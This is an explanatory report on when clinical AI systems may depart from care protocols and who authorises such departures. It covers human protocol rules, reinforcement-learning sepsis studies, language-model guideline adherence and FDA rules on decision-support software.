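# When clinical AI systems may depart from care protocols, and who authorises it

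## Protocols, guidelines and how people are allowed to depart from them

Hospitals, clinics, ambulance services and care homes do much of their daily work under written protocols, which set out what staff are to do for a given group of patients, who does it and when. Staff may depart from these protocols in known circumstances, and health services have procedures for allowing it. AI systems now advise on care, carry out steps of it and, in a few places, make decisions about it. They can also depart from protocols, so someone has to decide whether they may, on whose authority and within what limits. The procedures for human staff are the place to start, because any rule for software will have to work alongside them.

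### The basic terms

A guideline is published advice on good care for a condition, and it leaves the clinician to judge the individual case. A protocol is local and binding on the staff it covers. Hospitals often base protocols on guidelines. For example, if a national guideline advises treating suspected sepsis quickly, a hospital's protocol might require the triage nurse to take blood cultures and call a doctor within a set number of minutes.

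A standing order is a protocol that lets staff or a device act without a new order from a prescriber, someone legally allowed to order treatment. The American Medical Association's note *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* lists strep tests, urine tests and electrocardiograms as typical uses.

A care plan belongs to one patient. The rules for US psychiatric hospitals, as listed in CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026), give a fair picture of its contents: a diagnosis, short-term and long-range goals, the treatments in use and the responsibilities of each member of the team. (CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, is the agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.)

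A departure is an action or recommendation that differs from what the protocol in force prescribes for that patient, whether or not it is better. A departure is not the same as an error. A nurse who misreads a label and gives half the prescribed dose has both departed from the protocol and made an error. A nurse who gives the full dose to a patient whose kidneys cannot clear it harms the patient, but may have followed the protocol exactly. A doctor who sees the kidney result and deliberately halves the dose has departed from the protocol without making an error. If the protocol allows either of two antibiotics, doctors who choose differently are showing ordinary variation in practice, and neither has departed from it.

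A permission is a stated authority to depart from a protocol or guideline. It includes the scope, the conditions and the person or body that gave it. The term applies only to departures that someone chose or foresaw, because nobody gives permission for slips.

### Three grades of system

How much a permission has to cover depends on how much the system does by itself. One example is a hospital protocol for giving potassium to patients whose blood potassium has fallen.

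- An advisory system reads the laboratory result and proposes a dose. Nothing reaches the patient until a clinician accepts it.
- An executing system reads the same result, looks up the dose in the protocol and has the pump deliver it. It needs no fresh approval for each dose, but it may not change the protocol.
- An autonomous system looks at the potassium level, the heart rhythm and the patient's other drugs, chooses between giving potassium, stopping another drug and waiting, and then acts. No clinician approves each choice.

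The meaning of a departure depends on the system's grade. An advisory system can only suggest one, and a clinician can refuse it. An executing system has no authority to depart, so if a pump delivers a dose that is not in the protocol, that is a malfunction. Only an autonomous system can both choose a departure and apply it to the patient.

### Judgement under a guideline

Clinicians have the most freedom to depart from a document when it is only a guideline. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, includes a statement of responsibility with its recommendations. It expects professionals to take the guideline fully into account, alongside the patient's needs, preferences and values. But "it is not mandatory to apply the recommendations", and the guideline does not override the duty to make decisions that suit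 the individual, in consultation with them and their family or carers. Clinicians therefore do not need anyone's permission to depart from the guideline, though this does not settle whether a court would later find them liable.

### Standing orders in US hospitals

Standing orders raise the opposite problem, since they give authority to people who would otherwise have none. US hospitals that take part in Medicare must meet federal conditions, and one of these, 42 CFR 482.24(c)(3), covers standing orders. It dates from a set of changes that CMS published in the Federal Register (2012). A hospital may use standing orders, order sets and protocols for patient orders only if:

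- its medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders have reviewed and approved them
- they are consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines
- the same people review them regularly for continuing usefulness and safety
- the practitioner who ordered the treatment, or another who is responsible for the patient, promptly dates, times and signs the order in the patient's record.

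In *A-0457* (2013), a manual entry that explains the rule to hospital inspectors, CMS acknowledges that hospitals have no standard definition of a standing order. Whether the rule applies depends on who can start the treatment. If hospital policy lets a nurse begin treatment once the patient meets written criteria, the rule applies, whatever the hospital calls the document. It does not apply to an order set that is only a menu from which a doctor builds an order for one patient, because the doctor still decides. If only part of an order set lets nurses start treatment, the rule covers that part. In CMS's example, an order set includes nurse-initiated potassium replacement, and the hospital must put that component through the full review before including it in any doctor's menu.

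By the same distinction, an advisory system resembles the menu, and an executing system resembles the nurse who acts on written criteria. CMS forbids hospitals to use standing orders in any way that requires staff without ordering authority to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice. Autonomous systems are meant to make such decisions, so they have no counterpart here. These comparisons are only analogies, because the CMS entry is about nurses and other staff.

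The responsible practitioner signs the standing order after a nurse has acted on it (flu and pneumococcal vaccines are exempt) and must be able to modify, cancel, void or decline to sign an order that was not medically necessary for that patient. The record must show any such change or refusal. This is an override, a human's reversal of an action started under the protocol, although the patient may already have had the treatment. At the periodic review, which can be yearly, the hospital also checks whether staff carried out the order as written. If they did not, it considers whether the staff need more training or the protocol needs revision, so a pattern of departures can count as evidence against the protocol.

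CMS revised many entries in this part of the manual in March 2026 and did not list this one among the changes.

### Patient group directions in the United Kingdom

British practice also has a stricter instrument, the patient group direction (PGD). This is a written instruction that lets certain registered professionals, such as a nurse at a vaccination clinic, supply or give a medicine without a prescription to patients who fit a description. *Introduction to PGDs*, from Specialist Pharmacy Service, the NHS body that supports medicines use, allows no departure. The patient must fall exactly within the inclusion criteria and meet none of the exclusions. The nurse may supply only the medicine, formulation and quantity in the PGD, and cannot use clinical judgement to go beyond its criteria. A patient who does not meet the criteria goes to another service by the route set out in the PGD. A PGD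 therefore replaces departure with escalation, which means handing a case to a human with the authority to decide it.

All the judgement in a patient group direction (PGD) is exercised when it is written. NICE recommends a named lead author, a working group that includes a doctor or dentist and a pharmacist, and a separate group that reviews the proposal. The PGD is signed by a senior doctor or dentist, a senior pharmacist and someone acting for the authorising body, such as an NHS trust. The UK government's guidance page *Patient group directions* adds the signatures of the individual professionals who will work under the PGD. For each supply, the professional records the patient, how the patient met the criteria, the medicine and their own name. The PGD expires after three years at most, and new safety information or guidance should prompt an earlier review.

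NICE also says that PGDs should not be used for medicines that need frequent dose changes or complex monitoring, such as insulin and anticoagulants, or for managing long-term conditions, or when the diagnosis is still uncertain. A rule without exceptions is tolerable here partly because these limits exclude the patients who would most need an exception. The recommendations are themselves a guideline, and carry the usual statement that nobody is bound to apply them.

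### Ambulance crews and the physician on the line

Ambulance crews sometimes treat patients whose needs no protocol covers, often with no doctor present. American ambulance services usually handle this by having a physician whom crews can reach by radio or telephone. In Delaware, emergency medical technicians, who have less training than paramedics, work under the Delaware State Fire Commission's *BLS Standing Orders* (2026), which take effect on 1 November 2026. They may deviate from these orders only on a direct order from a physician serving as medical control at an approved base station or a state medical director directly involved in that patient's care.

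Pennsylvania gives crews more discretion. Its *ALS Protocols* (2023), which cover advanced life support, or paramedic-level care, acknowledge that written protocols cannot cover every situation. Crews must follow the protocols that apply, but the state health department expects them to use their training and judgement where following a protocol would harm the patient. A paramedic who believes that the protocol is not in the patient's best interest should contact a medical command physician "if possible", which leaves some discretion to a crew that cannot reach one. The department warns that justified deviations are rare. The crew should document the reason for any deviation, and every deviation is open to investigation.

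The Pennsylvania Code's *Medical command physician* also limits the physician on the line, who normally gives directions consistent with the protocols but may go against them "for good cause". In Maryland, a doctor who happens to be at the scene may direct the crew within the protocols, but the Code of Maryland Regulations' *Online Medical Direction* requires any direction that deviates from them to be approved through consultation with a base station or a system medical director. The authority to depart from protocols comes with an office in the emergency system, and a medical licence or greater expertise is not enough without one.

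### The immediate-hazard exception in clinical trials

Researchers who test medicines on people work under a still tighter rule, with one exception. The international standard for such trials is E6(R3), from the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and industry. The current consolidated text is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). In this standard, "protocol" instead means the research plan for the trial, which covers its objectives, design, selection of participants, their treatment and the statistics. An ethics committee approves the plan before anyone enrols.

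The investigator, usually a doctor running the trial at one site, may deviate from the trial plan only where this is necessary to eliminate an immediate hazard to participants. Any other change first needs the ethics committee's documented approval, except purely logistical or administrative changes where regulations allow them. For example, if a participant's blood pressure collapses halfway through an infusion that the plan says to complete, the investigator stops the infusion at once. The investigator then documents the deviation, promptly informs the sponsor responsible for the trial, and reports the hazard and the change to the ethics committee and, where applicable, the regulator. The report also includes any amendment the investigator proposes, which could change the plan for everyone in the trial.

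Investigators need a stronger reason to depart from a trial protocol than ambulance crews need to depart from theirs. A Pennsylvania paramedic may ask for permission to depart because the protocol is not in the patient's best interest. An investigator cannot use the exception just because they think another dose would suit the participant better. A trial has to produce reliable results as well as protect the people in it, and individual changes would spoil the comparison. The exception is therefore a poor model for everyday care, which is not an experiment, but its sequence of acting, reporting and proposing a change to the rule is easier to adopt.

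### How often human departures prove justified

The usual starting point is an observational study by Stephen Persell of Northwestern University in Chicago and colleagues, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in February 2010. It concerned quality measures, which use patients' records to check whether they received the recommended care. A patient who did not receive it counts as a failure even when the doctor had a good medical reason. In the study, doctors recorded such reasons as exceptions in the electronic record, and other physicians then reviewed them. The trade outlet Cardiovascular Business reported in *AIM* that the reviewers found 94 per cent of the exceptions appropriate.

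Persell's team concluded that peer review can expose "myths and misconceptions" among doctors but must become more efficient to be sustainable. They cautioned that results could differ at other sites or where money depended on the measures. Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* suggested that less peer review would be enough, at least without financial incentives. That inference is shaky because the 94 per cent figure comes from doctors whose reasons colleagues were going to read, so it doesn't measure how carefully doctors would record exceptions that nobody read.

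A larger study the following year had similar findings. Karen Kmetik of the American Medical Association and colleagues examined the records of 47,075 patients with coronary artery disease in five practices, using data from 2006 and 2007. Among patients for whom the software recommended a drug, 3.5 per cent had a recorded exception. According to HealthExec's *AIM*, the exceptions were usually valid reasons not to prescribe the drug, yet physicians frequently prescribed it anyway.

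England's payment scheme for general practices let doctors exclude patients from quality targets. Across 8,229 practices in 2008–9, the median exclusion rate was 2.7 per cent. About 41 per cent of the exclusions were for logistical reasons, 30 per cent for a patient's refusal and only 19 per cent for a clinical contraindication. The figures don't include a reviewer's judgement of each case, but they suggest that much of what looks like departure from recommended care has little to do with clinicians disagreeing with it.

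All this evidence is old, and it covers only departures from outpatient quality measures that doctors recorded. The American reviewers also judged whether the doctors' reasons were good, which does not show that patients did better. The 94 per cent figure is best read as a finding about doctors who had to write down their reasons. It is not a rate for paramedics or nurses, still less for software.

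### What the arrangements have in common

Guidelines leave departures to the clinician's own judgement, but in the other arrangements the same four elements recur. There is a named authoriser, whether a command physician, an ethics committee or the signatories of a PGD. There is a stated reason, usually of a kind the rule specifies in advance, such as harm to the patient, an immediate hazard or a treatment that was not medically necessary. Staff record the departure at the time or soon after. Someone later reviews it and can find fault with the individual, the protocol or both.

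When people must get approval or account for a departure varies a good deal. A Delaware technician needs the physician's approval before acting. A trial investigator faced with a hazard acts first and accounts for it afterwards. A nurse working under a patient group direction (PGD) relies on authority that others may have signed as much as three years before the patient arrived, and can only refer a patient who does not fit the direction.

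## Why an AI system's advice or action differs from the protocol

When a paramedic departs from a protocol, Pennsylvania expects the crew to record the reason. An AI system may give no reason, and a language model's stated reason may not match how it arrived at its answer, so reviewers have to find the cause. For example, a system might advise starting a second blood-pressure drug earlier than the hospital's protocol allows. Its developers may have trained it on records in which patients did better with early treatment. It may be repeating a guideline from another country, or one that has since changed. It may lack a fact about the patient that the bedside nurse knows. Each cause needs a different check, but the advice looks the same on the screen in every case.

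### Policies learned from patient records

Some systems depart from protocols because their developers did not train them to follow any. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. This produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state a patient can be in. Developers cannot let software experiment on patients, so they train it on records of past treatment and assign rewards to outcomes such as survival. The system then recommends the action with the highest expected reward, even if the protocol specifies a different one.

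Several research groups have tried this on sepsis, an infection that leads to life-threatening organ dysfunction. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and they adjust the doses as the patient's condition changes. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described a much-discussed early system, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step by 48 variables. Each of the 25 possible treatments combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The system was rewarded when a patient survived and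 penalised when a patient died, on a scale from −100 to +100.

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. The test patients received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and its policy would have raised this to 30 per cent. The team estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and the AI Clinician's at 84.5. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. The team said the system still needed testing in clinical trials.

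Jeter et al. (2019) soon criticised the paper in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, complaining that many researchers applying machine learning to health care had worked with relatively little oversight. A month later, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) gave further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, partly because the work spanned two very different fields, intensive care and machine learning.

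The finding about mortality is weaker than it looks because doctors tend to give unusual doses to patients who are getting worse. A large gap between the actual and the recommended dose may therefore be a sign of a sicker patient, not a cause of death. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, points out that hospital records show what clinicians chose but not what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Watching a single patient does not resolve this, and *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the influence of sepsis treatments on individual outcomes as largely unknowable because the physiology is so complex.

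### Off-policy evaluation

The values of 56.9 and 84.5 come from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from the records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. A common method is importance sampling. As *Computational medication regimen for Parkinson's disease using reinforcement learning* explains, it corrects for the mismatch between the data that doctors' decisions produced and the data that the new policy would produce. Each patient's record gets a weight:

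w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the patient's state at decision t and aₜ is the action that the doctor took. The numerator, π, is the probability that the new policy would take this action in this state, and the denominator, μ, is the probability that doctors would take it. The symbol ∏ means multiplying the ratios for all the decisions in the record. If Gᵢ is the outcome score of patient i, the estimated value of the new policy over n patients is:

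V = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ

The AI Clinician team used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of weights. This makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias in small samples.

Suppose the new policy always gives a drug that doctors gave to a quarter of similar patients. If there is only one decision, patients who didn't get the drug have a weight of zero, and each patient who did has a weight of 1/0.25, or 4, so that together they represent the whole group.

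Records in which clinicians made the same choices as the system throughout become scarcer as the number of decisions grows. If clinicians chose the system's preferred action 10 per cent of the time at each of five independent decisions, 1 in 100,000 records (0.1⁵) would match throughout. A database of 79,073 admissions, the size of the AI Clinician's test set, would on average contain less than one such record. Real decisions are not independent, and doctors' doses were close to the AI Clinician's more often than in this example (about 58 per cent of the time for vasopressors and 36 per cent for fluids). But a stay could include 18 decisions, so even a very large database may hold few patients whose treatment resembled the system's policy from start to finish.

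Importance sampling can also give a high score to an obviously bad policy. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from such patients, so these patients' records get weights close to zero. Most of the deaths then drop out of the calculation, and the policy scores well. The method also needs μ, the probability of each action under the doctors' practice, which researchers have to estimate for human clinicians. The same paper notes that earlier research had judged all off-policy evaluation methods unreliable for sepsis.

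A good score is therefore a reason to run a trial, but not enough to justify departing from a protocol. If patients are randomly assigned to the new policy, the groups should be similar in everything else, including factors nobody recorded. Developers can also cap the doses a learned policy may recommend, but a cap only limits harm and does not show whether the advice is right.

### The 2025 vasopressin study

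Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure stays dangerously low, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but the best time to do so is uncertain. In a more recent, narrower study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to start vasopressin. They trained the model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, then compared its advice with doctors' decisions for 10,217 patients in 227 other hospitals.

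| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median blood lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule would have given vasopressin to far more patients than usual care did, and to patients who were less ill, but usual care may itself differ from written protocols. Current guidelines recommend vasopressin once norepinephrine reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 µg/kg/min, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. If a hospital's protocol set the minimum at 0.25, at least half of the starts recommended by the rule would depart from it.

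When doctors' actions matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19 per cent lower than when they did not (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This is an association in old records, and Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test the rule on patients. They adjusted for recorded differences between patients and calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the result if it was linked to both matching the rule and mortality by about 46 per cent each. Their data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and either could be linked that strongly.

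The association also depended on how the team set up the model. The main analysis used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. With a factor of 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant. It was also not significant when the team used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when it weighted each part of the reward equally.

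Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, examined that reward and warned that many small gains could outweigh the penalty for death. The model lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 point for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose, so 20 reductions would offset the penalty for one death before discounting. Vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, so the reward favours the drug whether or not it saves lives. However, the rule also scored better than doctors when the team evaluated mortality on its own.

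Murray and colleagues also object to the simple rules the team used for comparison. One rule called for vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, which is well above the guideline range, so doing better than it proves little.

Randomised trials give the learned rule limited support. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that two large trials, VASST and VANISH, confirmed that vasopressin reduces the norepinephrine dose but did not show lower mortality overall. In VASST, less severely ill patients did better on vasopressin (35.8 per cent died within 90 days, against 46.1 per cent in the comparison group), which is consistent with starting it earlier. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, argues that survival depends on how ill patients are when they start the drug rather than on the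 exact timing. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

A trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho should give better evidence on when to start vasopressin. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*, each hospital alternates between a threshold of 0.1 and one of 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine or its equivalent, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and a primary completion date of 31 July 2026, and no results seem to have appeared yet. If the lower threshold reduces deaths,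 this will support the learned rule's general advice to start earlier, but not its hour-by-hour recommendations.

### Outdated rules and rules from elsewhere

Language models generate text from patterns in their training text, which contains old editions of guidelines and more guidance from some countries than from others. A model may therefore depart from a protocol by reproducing a rule that was correct three years ago or is correct in a different health system.

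Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, measured both problems in seven of Google's Gemini models in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*. They built patient scenarios from *BMJ Best Practice*, an online reference for clinicians, including 630 in which the recommendations had recently changed. Without guideline text, the models followed the new recommendation in 70.9 per cent of cases on average and often gave the old one. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the revised text added 15.0.

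The models also did better on American guidance than on international guidance, by 11.1 points on average. Some answers gave British details, such as the 999 emergency number, but still applied American thresholds for diagnosis or treatment. When the researchers supplied the correct international edition, average adherence on those cases rose, but only to 77.0 per cent.

A hospital can test for this cause by giving the system the current local protocol and running the case again. If the departure disappears and nothing about the patient supported it, it was probably an error of recall. The hospital can also check whether the advice matches an older edition or another country's edition. However, supplying documents could make the advice worse if the hospital forgets to replace an old file. When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave the models a superseded edition, adherence to current guidance was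 lower than with no document.

### Missing facts about the patient

A system can apply a rule correctly to incomplete information about the patient. The vasopressin model represented each hour by 14 changing measurements. Two patients might have the same blood pressure, lactate and drug doses, but one has just had the abscess that caused their sepsis drained, while the source of the other's sepsis is still unknown. The model would give the same advice for both. Murray and colleagues call this state aliasing, and recommend adding recent trends, past treatment and facts such as whether the patient received the right antibiotics in time.

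Records can also give an AI system information that doctors at the bedside lacked. Komorowski's team acknowledged that the AI Clinician had some laboratory values that doctors would not have had when they made their decisions. A system tested this way could appear to make better choices than doctors simply because it had more information, and it would lose this advantage in live use.

Language models have similar difficulty when the diagnosis is uncertain. Bergamaschi and colleagues let one model choose up to five guideline titles for each case. It found the right guideline in 97.3 per cent of treatment cases, where the condition was usually known or suspected, but in only 56.1 per cent of cases where the task was to work out what the patient might have.

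One can test whether a missing fact caused the departure by adding it and seeing whether the advice changes. If a system recommends a full dose of a drug and switches to the protocol's reduced dose once it has the kidney result, the departure was an error. Sometimes the protocol omits the relevant fact. If it sets one dose for everyone and the system reduces the dose because of poor kidney function, the departure may well be an improvement, and a pharmacist can check the calculation.

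*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a plan together with the findings that would change it. In one case, a 68-year-old patient with scarred lungs who depended on oxygen had a possible cancer recurrence. The system ranked cautious local radiotherapy first, subject to tests confirming the recurrence and showing that the patient's lungs could tolerate treatment. If the tests ruled out radiotherapy, the plan moved to palliative or supportive care. A reviewer can check such a plan more easily than a bare recommendation because it shows which missing facts the advice depends on.

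### Guidelines that conflict

Most guidelines deal with one disease, but many patients have several. A patient who recently had a stent placed in a heart artery may need drugs that prevent clotting. If the patient then starts bleeding from a stomach ulcer, the protocol for bleeding may call for stopping those drugs. Any plan then departs from one of the two protocols, and whether a reviewer counts the AI system's advice as a departure depends on which protocol the reviewer checks first.

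Wang and colleagues selected 100 complex lung cancer cases and found that guideline recommendations were unclear in 74 of them. In 63, interacting factors prevented doctors from using a standard pathway directly, and in 47, other illnesses or limits on treatment created a major conflict. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so these figures do not show how common these problems are among lung cancer patients generally.

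To judge whether the system chose well, reviewers need to compare the harm that each course would probably cause this patient, because agreement with either guideline does not settle the question. This comparison usually requires specialists in both diseases and knowledge of the patient's priorities. For the patient with the stent, reviewers would weigh the risk of a clot in the artery against the risk of further bleeding. If the system recommended stopping the drugs without considering the stent, its advice was unsound even if the specialists would have stopped them too.

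### Protocols that have fallen behind the evidence

Sometimes the system's advice differs from the protocol because it reflects newer guidance. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the *BMJ Best Practice* text from December 2025 with that from September 2026 and found substantive clinical updates in 140 of the American edition's 354 topics. Many of these changes may have been small, but local protocols reviewed every one to three years can easily fall behind.

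A reviewer can check this cause by looking for a guideline, trial or safety warning that postdates the protocol and covers patients like this one. If a hospital's protocol names an antibiotic that a national guideline has since withdrawn because of resistance, a system that recommends the replacement is probably right. The vasopressin rule fails this check because its support comes mainly from the same kind of records that produced it. When newer evidence supports the system, the hospital should revise the protocol, since every patient under it would otherwise receive the older treatment.

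### How closely language models follow guidelines

In the main part of their study, Bergamaschi and colleagues tested seven Gemini models on 3,200 scenarios covering diagnosis, investigation, treatment and complications. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded every answer, including its own, on a four-point scale from major deviation, such as an unsafe dose, to adherence. Only the top grade counted as adherent. Without extra help, adherence ranged from 71.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 83.1 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Adherence for Gemini 3.8 Flash rose to 96.2 per cent when the researchers gave it the exact section of guidance it needed. Major deviations stayed below 1 per cent throughout. The study covered only Google's smaller models, and the automated grades matched physicians' grades exactly in 89 per cent of a 200-case sample.

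In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) trained a model to reproduce the steps in cancer guidelines as well as the final answer. On the MedGUIDE benchmark, it scored 82.5 for accuracy and 73.5 for guideline adherence. The scores differ partly because a model can reach the right answer by a route that isn't in the guideline, or follow a valid route and still give the wrong answer.

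These figures are for models working alone. Bergamaschi and colleagues also asked nine primary care physicians to write plans for 200 scenarios, then revise them after seeing an AI recommendation. Adherence rose from 50.5 to 70.0 per cent, with the largest gain in specialist cases, from 30.2 to 60.4 per cent. Most of the improvement came from adding tests, treatments and referrals that the doctors had left out. But in their revisions, the doctors also added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0 per cent of scenarios and dropped a necessary test in 3.5 per cent.

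The starting figure of 50.5 per cent is not a reliable measure of everyday practice, because more than half of the scenarios involved hospital or specialist care and doctors write shorter plans than language models do. The study also had no group that revised its plans without AI, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

Wang and colleagues included comparison groups in their larger study, in which 250 physicians wrote 2,250 lung cancer plans. The plans scored 53.4 out of 100 when the doctors had no help, 61.1 when they could search a reference collection, and 66.3 when they used the AI system, which drew on the same collection. Search alone therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement seen with the AI system. The scores measure how fully the plans met the experts' requirements, and the study did not follow any patients.

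The most relevant evidence on effects on patients is a cluster-randomised trial of a generative AI decision aid in primary care, which Agweyu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Such a trial randomly assigns whole groups, such as clinics, to work with or without the tool. According to Bergamaschi and colleagues' summary, the decision aid improved documentation and the quality of treatment plans but did not produce a statistically significant reduction in treatment failure within 14 days. An earlier study of essentially the same system had reported fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The trial does not rule out a benefit to patients, but it shows that better treatment plans do not prove one.

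### Why adherence scores cannot credit a justified departure

An adherence score measures how closely a plan matches a reference answer. In the study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, the scenarios and the reference answers both came from the same guidance, so the guidance counted as correct by design. A plan can still get the top grade with an appropriate alternative, such as an equivalent drug from the same class. But if a doctor leaves out a recommended scan because a frail patient would refuse any treatment that might follow, the plan loses marks for an omission. The score does not distinguish this doctor from one who forgot the scan. The researchers acknowledge that good care often requires departing from guidance because of a patient's preferences, limited resources or several illnesses at once. They also warn that their scoring may favour exhaustive lists of tests.

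Using more than one reference answer solves part of the problem. Bhatt and Zitnik point out that several valid sequences of decisions can lead to the same answer, so scoring against only one penalises the others. They therefore compare a model's reasoning with several plausible sequences. Wang and colleagues asked 20 senior physicians to define a range of acceptable strategies for each of 40 cases, including the conditions under which some would apply. This gives credit for alternatives the physicians thought of beforehand, but a sound plan that none of them had considered still needs a separate clinical judgement.

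A reviewer needs to know the reason for a departure, and the facts about the patient that support that reason, to judge whether it was justified. Researchers also need outcomes from a fair comparison to judge whether such departures improve care. An adherence score includes none of this information. The exceptions in Persell's study included the reasons but not the outcomes.

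## Who can authorise a departure: regulator, maker, hospital, clinician and patient

Departing from a protocol requires authority as well as a good reason. An ambulance crew can usually get that authority by calling one physician, but with an AI system several parties share it. A regulator decides whether a company may sell the system and for what purpose, and the company writes the instructions. The hospital decides whether to install it and under what local rules. A clinician accepts or rejects its advice, and the patient may refuse the treatment. Any of them can block a departure, and most departures need the agreement of more than one.

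### Software that US device rules do not cover

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software, which gives clinicians information or advice about a patient's care. It is exempt only if it meets all four criteria in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

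1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a published guideline.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
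4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Small differences in design can decide whether a product is exempt. Software that uses a single laboratory blood glucose result can be exempt, but software that analyses continuous glucose monitor readings is a device. The FDA also considers urgency, reasoning that a clinician with little time cannot check the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) therefore classify software as a device if it detects sepsis from a patient's records and sounds an alarm.

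The exemption lets the maker sell the software without asking the FDA first, but it does not authorise a departure from anything, and there may be no regulator's document for a hospital to consult. The exemption also depends on a human reader. An emergency physician who works for an AI company writes in the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026) that it covers AI only with a doctor in the loop. The FDA's definition of a health care professional also includes nurses and pharmacists, but the exemption does not cover a system that treats patients by itself.

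### Enforcement discretion for a single recommendation

Until January 2026, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave the clinician one specific answer instead of a list of options. This was awkward for makers when only one option made sense. The agency then kept its interpretation of the law but announced a policy of enforcement discretion, meaning that it would not enforce the device requirements against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria.

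The FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of similar products. It does not intend to act against software that recommends a particular approved antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use. If the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it needs the FDA's authorisation. Similarly, a tool may estimate a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test without authorisation, but it needs authorisation to estimate the risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours.

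Covington, a law firm, notes that the FDA does not explain how developers should judge whether a single recommendation is clinically appropriate, or when a decision becomes time-critical. It also does not address tools that rely on new kinds of data or emerging evidence. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, add that the FDA can withdraw its discretion if it sees a need, whereas an exemption in the statute would stand until Congress changed it.

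The guidance could also face a challenge in court. The FDA issued it without first inviting public comment, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) questions whether the agency's own procedures allowed this for changes this large. The same law firm says some of the single-answer examples could satisfy the third criterion. Faruq and Deoras list them as failing it, and on that reading the software's makers depend entirely on the FDA choosing not to enforce its requirements.

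### Whether advice against a guideline could qualify

If a guideline recommends drug A for a condition and the software recommends only drug B, the maker would struggle to argue that B is the only appropriate option, because the guideline is good evidence that A is one too. *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, from the consultancy Hardian Health, also interprets the policy to mean that software is still a device if it gives one recommendation when other appropriate ones exist.

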